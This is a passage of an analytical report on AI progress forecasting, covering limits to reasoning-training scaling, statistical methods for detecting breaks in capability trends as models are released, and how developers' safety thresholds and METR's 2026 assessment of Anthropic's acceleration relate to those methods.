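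Reasoning training can't keep growing faster than total training compute once it is as large as the rest of training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that reasoning training, growing tenfold every few months, would reach the limit of total training compute within perhaps a year. Its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole. At tenfold every three to five months, a reasoning stage that used 10²⁴ operations in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, would reach 10²⁶ between October 2025 and February 2026. A stage that used 10²³ would get there between January and July 2026. Some developers may have reached the limit sooner. Epoch notes that xAI's launch slide for Grok 4, in July 2025, implied as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

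Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, adds that reinforcement learning is an expensive way to improve a model. From OpenAI's benchmark data he estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much of this training to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. Multiplying the training by R is therefore worth about as much as multiplying inference compute by √R:

- growth of tenfold every four months is 1,000-fold a year, worth 32 times the inference compute;
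- growth of fourfold a year is worth only twice the inference compute.

If gains follow the logarithm of compute, the yearly contribution of reinforcement learning falls to a fifth of its earlier level. Reasoning models' scores rose 14 points a year, while other models' rose 6 to 11. If reinforcement learning supplied all of that difference, the ECI's pace should drop to between 8 and 11.5 points a year. Popst makes the same argument in general terms, that developers were rapidly expanding expensive methods from a very low base.

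The opposing argument is that developers will find something else to improve. Bengio and colleagues infer that more clever techniques remain undiscovered, because models have improved without larger training runs, and think continued progress is more likely than a plateau. Developers can also keep lengthening answers. Ord expects most future gains from reasoning training to come that way, but users pay for the extra computing every time they ask a question.

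The 2026 scores do not show the predicted slowdown. Reasoning records rose by about 13 points a year from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and by about 17 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the pace had dropped to between 8 and 11.5 points a year after Gemini 3 Pro, the September record would have been between 159 and 162, not 167. However, GPT-6 Astra is the only one of these records set after July 2026, the latest date by which the limit should have taken effect. If a developer reached the limit late, there would have been little time for a slowdown to appear in its scores.

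The gains from reinforcement learning could also be fading while something else makes up the difference. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though Infobae reports that this figure is very uncertain. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raises the possibility that faster progress in the spring of 2026 came from an unusually large increase in training compute that developers could not repeat. Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between these explanations. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company withheld exactly what drives its speed-up because publishing it could help others go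 faster.

Measurements on real research work also show continued but uneven gains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. If success falls with task length along METR's S-shaped curve, the 50% horizon on this work doubled about twice in seven months, twice the pace of METR's long-run trend. Naam is more pessimistic because the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. Both conclusions can be right, because agents can start to succeed at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

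## Watching for the next break as models are released

An F test is a single test of a finished series, but a forecaster watching for the next break has a series that grows with every release and must decide each time whether to raise an alarm. Some AI developers have tied safety commitments to the pace of progress, so a false or late alarm can now affect how they handle a model.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

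A test's 5% false alarm rate holds only if the analyst runs it once. Repeating the test after each release raises the chance that noise alone will pass the threshold. In 1969 the medical statistician Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated this increase for a simple test of an average, repeated after each equal-sized batch of data.

| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
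| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The probability is lower when an analyst repeats the test as models are released, because each check reuses most of the data from the one before, but it keeps rising as checks are added. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how large running totals of random noise can become, implies that an analyst who keeps testing at a fixed level will eventually report a break that did not happen.

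At seven frontier records a year, 20 checks take almost three years. The analyst could divide the 5% false-alarm rate among them and test each time at 0.25%, but this loses statistical power because the checks overlap heavily, and it requires a fixed end date. Sequential methods instead set one threshold for the whole monitoring period.

### CUSUM

The British statistician E. S. Page published the CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") in 1954 for quality control in factories. The analyst forecasts each new score from the old line and divides the forecast error by its usual size σ to get z. A running total then collects the errors:

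S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

The analyst raises an alarm when the total S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the smallest excess worth detecting, so ordinary scores pull S down. S can't fall below zero. Otherwise, a long run of weak models would create a deficit that later strong models had to offset before S could reach h.

The six records set after Gemini 3 Pro can serve as a trial run. The forecasts come from the old and new ECI slopes, as before, and the settings are σ = 1.6 points, k = 0.5 and h = 4.

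| Model | Released | Excess over old slope | S | Excess over new slope | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | +1.5 | 0.4 | +1.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | +1.3 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | +3.1 | 2.2 | +1.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | +5.1 | 4.9 | +2.0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | +4.8 | 7.4 | +0.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | +7.3 | 11.4 | +1.7 | 1.4 |

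GPT-5.4 Pro exceeded the old slope's prediction by 3.1 points, or 1.94σ, so S rises by 1.94 − 0.5 = 1.44. A forecaster who still believed in the old slope in November 2025 would have had an alarm in April, after four records, but one who had accepted the new slope and was watching for a further break would have had none by September.

That may have changed in November. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, which is 5 or 6 points above the new slope's forecast and would push S just past 4. But a difference in scale could also explain the gap. GPT-4 scores 122 on the same chart, but it scored almost 126 in an earlier edition of the index. The analyst needs to repeat the whole run with scores from one edition before announcing a break.

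The date of the alarm also depends on the starting point. If Gemini 3 Pro happened to score 1.6 points below its trend, correcting for that moves the alarm against the old slope from April to September.

The next table shows what a forecaster gives up by choosing a higher threshold. The figures are approximate and assume that the old line and σ are known exactly, that errors are independent and normal, and that seven records appear each year. The last column ignores noise.

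| h | Average gap between false alarms | Records needed to detect a steady excess of 1σ | Records needed to detect a rise from 8 to 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 records (6 years) | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 119 records (17 years) | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 338 records (48 years) | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 938 records (134 years) | 10 | 5 |

Raising h by 1 makes false alarms about three times rarer and, when the excess is steady, delays detection by only about two more records. The added delay is even smaller when the slope changes, because the excess grows with each release. This makes CUSUM attractive for a forecaster who is confident of the old trend line.

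However, nobody has 48 years of stable AI progress, and small errors in the old line add up. If the analyst's old slope is 1 point a year too low, S passes 4 at the fifteenth record, just over two years after the start, even without any noise. Refitting the line from time to time corrects this, but a refit that includes the newest scores can hide a real break.

### Chu, Stinchcombe and White's boundary

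CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but one will still occur given enough time. *Monitoring Structural Change* (1996), by the econometricians Chu, Stinchcombe and White, presents a method that limits the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. The method needs a historical period of m scores that the analyst is willing to treat as free of breaks.

The analyst forecasts each score using only the scores before it, divides the error by its standard error, and adds up these errors from the beginning of the history. There is no resetting to zero. With n scores in total, the analyst announces a break when the size of the sum exceeds

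√(n · (a² + ln(n/m)))

For a 5% chance of a false alarm over unlimited monitoring, a² is 7.78. Without a break, the sum has a standard deviation of about √n, so the boundary starts at √7.78 = 2.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary one-time test. The logarithm then raises the boundary fast enough to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, but slowly enough that the sum can still cross it after a real break.

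With 17 historical scores, the threshold for the sum is 11.5 at the start of monitoring and 13.6 after six more releases. If the pace suddenly rises from 8 to 15 points a year and σ is 1.6, the sum takes about seven releases, or a year, to cross the threshold. CUSUM with h = 4 took four releases. For a steady excess of 1σ, the sum takes about 17 releases, compared with 8 for CUSUM.

The method takes longer to detect a break that starts later. If the same excess of 1σ begins after 20 uneventful releases, the sum takes about 24 releases to cross the boundary, because the old errors remain in the sum and widen the boundary. So this method suits a regulator or a board that wants to act on one alarm and must avoid a false one. CUSUM is better for an engineer deciding whether to look at the data more closely.

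The 5% holds for large samples, and 17 scores is a small sample. It also requires a stable history, and the ECI's history is not stable. Starting the history in 2024 would exclude the old pace but leave only about 12 records up to November 2025.

### Bayesian online change-point detection

Ryan Adams and David MacKay described another approach in 2007. Instead of a yes or no, it gives a probability that a break has happened. The analyst tracks the run length r, the number of releases since the last break, and assigns a probability to every possible value. The analyst also chooses a hazard H, the chance of a break at any one release. After a new score x, one common form of the update is:

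- the current run continues: new P(r + 1) ∝ P(r) · (1 − H) · p(x given the scores in that run);
- a new run begins: new P(1) ∝ H · p(x given no earlier scores).

The analyst then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A new run gives a wider forecast than an established one, so a score far from the old line shifts probability towards a recent break.

A simplified example with one kind of break shows how much depends on H. Suppose a break would raise every later score by 2σ, and the next model scores 2.5σ above the old trend line, or 4 points if σ is 1.6. That score is e³ ≈ 20 times as likely after a break as without one. The following model scores 1.5σ above the line, and that score is 2.7 times as likely after a break.

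| Assumed frequency of breaks | Probability after one score | Probability after two |
|---|---|---|
| One every 14 releases (2 years) | 61% | 83% |
| One every 70 releases (10 years) | 23% | 46% |

The scores are identical in both rows. The ECI shows perhaps one or two breaks in AI progress, too few to establish their long-run frequency, so an analyst should publish results for several values of H.

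The analyst now has to choose the probability at which to act. If H and the other assumptions are right, an analyst who acts at 90% will be wrong at most one time in ten, and one who acts at 60% will act sooner but be wrong up to four times in ten. Planners usually want to know how likely an alarm is to be wrong, and neither CUSUM nor the Chu boundary provides this. The full method also has to allow for breaks of any size, which usually makes one high score less convincing than it is here.

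All three methods will raise far more alarms than the tables indicate if errors persist from one model to the next and the analyst ignores this. If half of each deviation carries over to the next model, for example, the running total of the errors wanders about 1.7 times as far as it would with independent errors.

### Thresholds that depend on the pace of progress

Three of the developers that tie safeguards to measured capabilities have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and each expresses that threshold at least partly as a rate of progress.

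- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its threshold at "dramatic acceleration", which the company takes to mean a doubled pace of progress.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives two ways to reach its highest level, Critical. One is a generation of improvement in "1/5th the wall-clock time" that equivalent progress took in 2024, kept up for several months.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It gives no number.

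These thresholds are far apart. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which took four months and added about 5 points to the ECI. A fifth of that time is under four weeks, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 65 points a year. Doubling the recent frontier pace would give about 31 points a year. No estimate for any developer comes close to 65.

A doubled pace is harder to confirm because it stands out less. Confirming one takes six or seven months of records, as with Anthropic's index, and in that time developers would make at least as much progress as they previously made in a year.

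The wording also leaves open what causes the speed-up. A company might double its progress by buying more chips, hiring, or using its own AI systems. Only the use of AI creates the feedback loop that the thresholds are meant to detect, but capability scores are the same in each case.

### The five-times rule

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a common minimum for safety thresholds that outsiders could check. They object that companies set thresholds with little justification and often test them with private evaluations, so a company can choose a weaker or less verifiable trigger than its competitors. They base thresholds for cyber attacks and biological weapons on expected harm, but use the observed rate of progress for AI research because faster research is not tied to any one route to harm.

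The proposed procedure is to quantify AI progress, determine a baseline trend, and decide whether a new model breaks it. The threshold is a rate of progress five times a fixed baseline over at least three months. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the calculation gives 43.6 points a year, which is 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4 and well below the threshold.

A slope between two models is noisy, with a standard error of √2 · σ/Δt, where Δt is the time between them in years. With σ = 1.6, a measured slope of 43.6 points a year would leave these ranges for the true ratio, treating the baseline as exact:

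| Time between the models | Standard error (points a year) | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 13.6 | 1.0 to 4.3 |
| 3 months | 9.1 | 1.6 to 3.7 |
| 6 months | 4.5 | 2.1 to 3.2 |
| 12 months | 2.3 | 2.4 to 2.9 |

After three months, the minimum the rule allows, the measurement can show whether progress is five times as fast, but not whether it has doubled in speed. To reach the fivefold threshold, scores would have to rise by 20.5 points in three months, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which took 14 months to cover. Noise would have to exceed seven standard errors to cause a false alarm, which is almost impossible.

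The drawback is that a real tripling would never raise an alarm. If progress ran at exactly five times the baseline rate, 15 months' worth of ordinary progress would also occur during three months of watching. Anterola and colleagues say that their minimum covers the wording of all three companies, and any company may adopt a stricter one. In practice, the minimum matches OpenAI's threshold much better than Anthropic's.

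A rule that used the same short window to detect a doubling would have the opposite problem. A steady pace of 16.4 points a year would appear to have doubled in 3.5% of single checks, and an analyst would make many of them. A one-time jump of 4.1 points would also double the slope over three months. Four of the five developers that switched to reasoning models gained about that much or more from the switch, so the rule could mistake a one-time gain from a new training method for a lasting change of pace. Doubling the slope over 12 months would take a jump four times as large.

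The proposal's fixed baseline is a good feature because a moving baseline, such as the previous year's pace, would hide a steady acceleration. In this invented example, the pace grows by half each year.

| Year | Pace (points a year) | Ratio to previous year | Ratio to year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | – | 1.0 |
| 1 | 24 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 36 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 54 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 81 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

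The pace reaches twice its year 0 level by year 2 and passes five times that level in year 4, but it never doubles from one year to the next.

With a fixed baseline, though, the result depends heavily on which period the baseline covers. If the baseline were the hinge's old slope of 8.3 points a year and the two scales were comparable, Mythos Preview's rate of 43.6 would be 5.3 times as fast and would cross the threshold. Any such rule should therefore specify the baseline's dates and value before the next model is released.

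### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which includes internal test results. Its system card for Mythos Preview, the technical document published with the model, reported that the trend had steepened. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and did not think its threshold had been crossed. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 then placed that model on the trend from before Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's later reports found no sustained doubling.

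An upward bend that depends on the last point is weak evidence of a new slope, and a later model from a smaller class that falls on the old line is weak evidence against one. Mythos belongs to a new class of larger models, priced at about five times as much as Opus, so Opus 4.7 may show only that Opus models were still improving at their old rate. If size explains the jump in Mythos's score, the jump is a level shift rather than a new slope.

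*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* accepts the jump as real and converts it into 2.86 doublings of METR's time horizon in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6. That would raise the horizon from 12 hours to 87, or more than two working weeks. METR's chart, as Globaia reports it, put the frontier in April 2026 at about 17 hours, only half a doubling above Opus 4.6. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the 17-hour figure does not disprove the larger jump, but the 87-hour estimate has no independent support.

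The AECI also changed during 2026. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic calculated Claude Opus 4.8's score from 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches, and that the values for older models shifted slightly. An outsider who takes one score from each system card therefore mixes versions of the index, and even small shifts can affect a slope measured over only two or three months.

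By autumn, Anthropic's own estimates had risen. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Opus 5.5. The later estimate for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Its central judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The earlier disputes relied on trend lines fitted to public scores, but METR also had other evidence.

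METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The passages that Mowshowitz quotes from METR list the evidence they had:

- benchmark and AECI scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks;
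- records of training compute and of the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods;
- headcount, code output and spending on AI agents;
- internal surveys and about 15 interviews, whose agreed scope excluded the most sensitive topics.

Globaia reads METR's chart as showing the slope rising from about 15 points a year to about 29, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 does not include the uncertainty from METR's analysis choices. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that reasonable alternatives gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

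Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is catching up. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make their older scores too high and recent progress look slower when they are included. Public scores are not enough to determine which explanation is right, but tests that no developer had seen could help.

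Surveys suggest a larger effect than the benchmarks do. The Indian Express reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This can be consistent with a doubled pace, because people may be much faster at the work AI can do but still have to wait for experiments, chips or decisions. But self-reports are weak evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it criticised a similar survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

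Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's staff disagreed about the evidence, and that METR warned the speed-up might be confined to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the project and is not confident of that conclusion.

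Redactions are still the biggest limitation for outsiders. The full report that METR gave Anthropic ran to about 100 pages, according to Mowshowitz. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to say how much they depend on what Anthropic removed, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on everything except the benchmark trend.

The published benchmark trend has other explanations. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits well. METR had argued only against a jump with no change of slope. The lower slope ratio matters for Anthropic's threshold because 1.9 is nearly a doubling and 1.63 is not. When the data contain both a jump and a moderate acceleration, fitting a single line or a hinge makes the acceleration look larger than it is.

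nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a comment on METR's report, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The comment argues that the 2024 break in the ECI frontier reflected a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up then but had their own in late 2025, also about twofold and also visible in the public ECI. On this view, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and AI assistance is not needed to explain the second break.

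The argument is a good reason to fit a separate trend for each developer. A combined series can bend when a faster developer takes the lead, even if no developer has changed pace. Todd describes the same effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share rises.

This explanation of the cause has a gap. Anthropic had already gained from reasoning training with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so if such training also caused the later break, Anthropic must have waited until about October to expand it. That could be true, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It would be harder to explain by a single expansion of reasoning training why the estimated speed-up kept growing as newer models arrived, from 1.7 to 1.9 times, but that increase is small compared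 with the uncertainty of either estimate.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed, though she described this as her own reading.

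Whether that is right depends partly on whether the threshold counts progress from all causes or only from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). A doubling from all causes is then within the margin of error, while a doubling from AI alone is probably still ahead.

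Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He promised a company report on the pace of progress and where Anthropic stands against its scaling policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). So that others could check the report, Anthropic could publish AECI scores for all its models in a single edition and fix the baseline period and alarm rule in advance. Outsiders could then run a CUSUM on the series, even if the reasons for the speed-up stayed secret.
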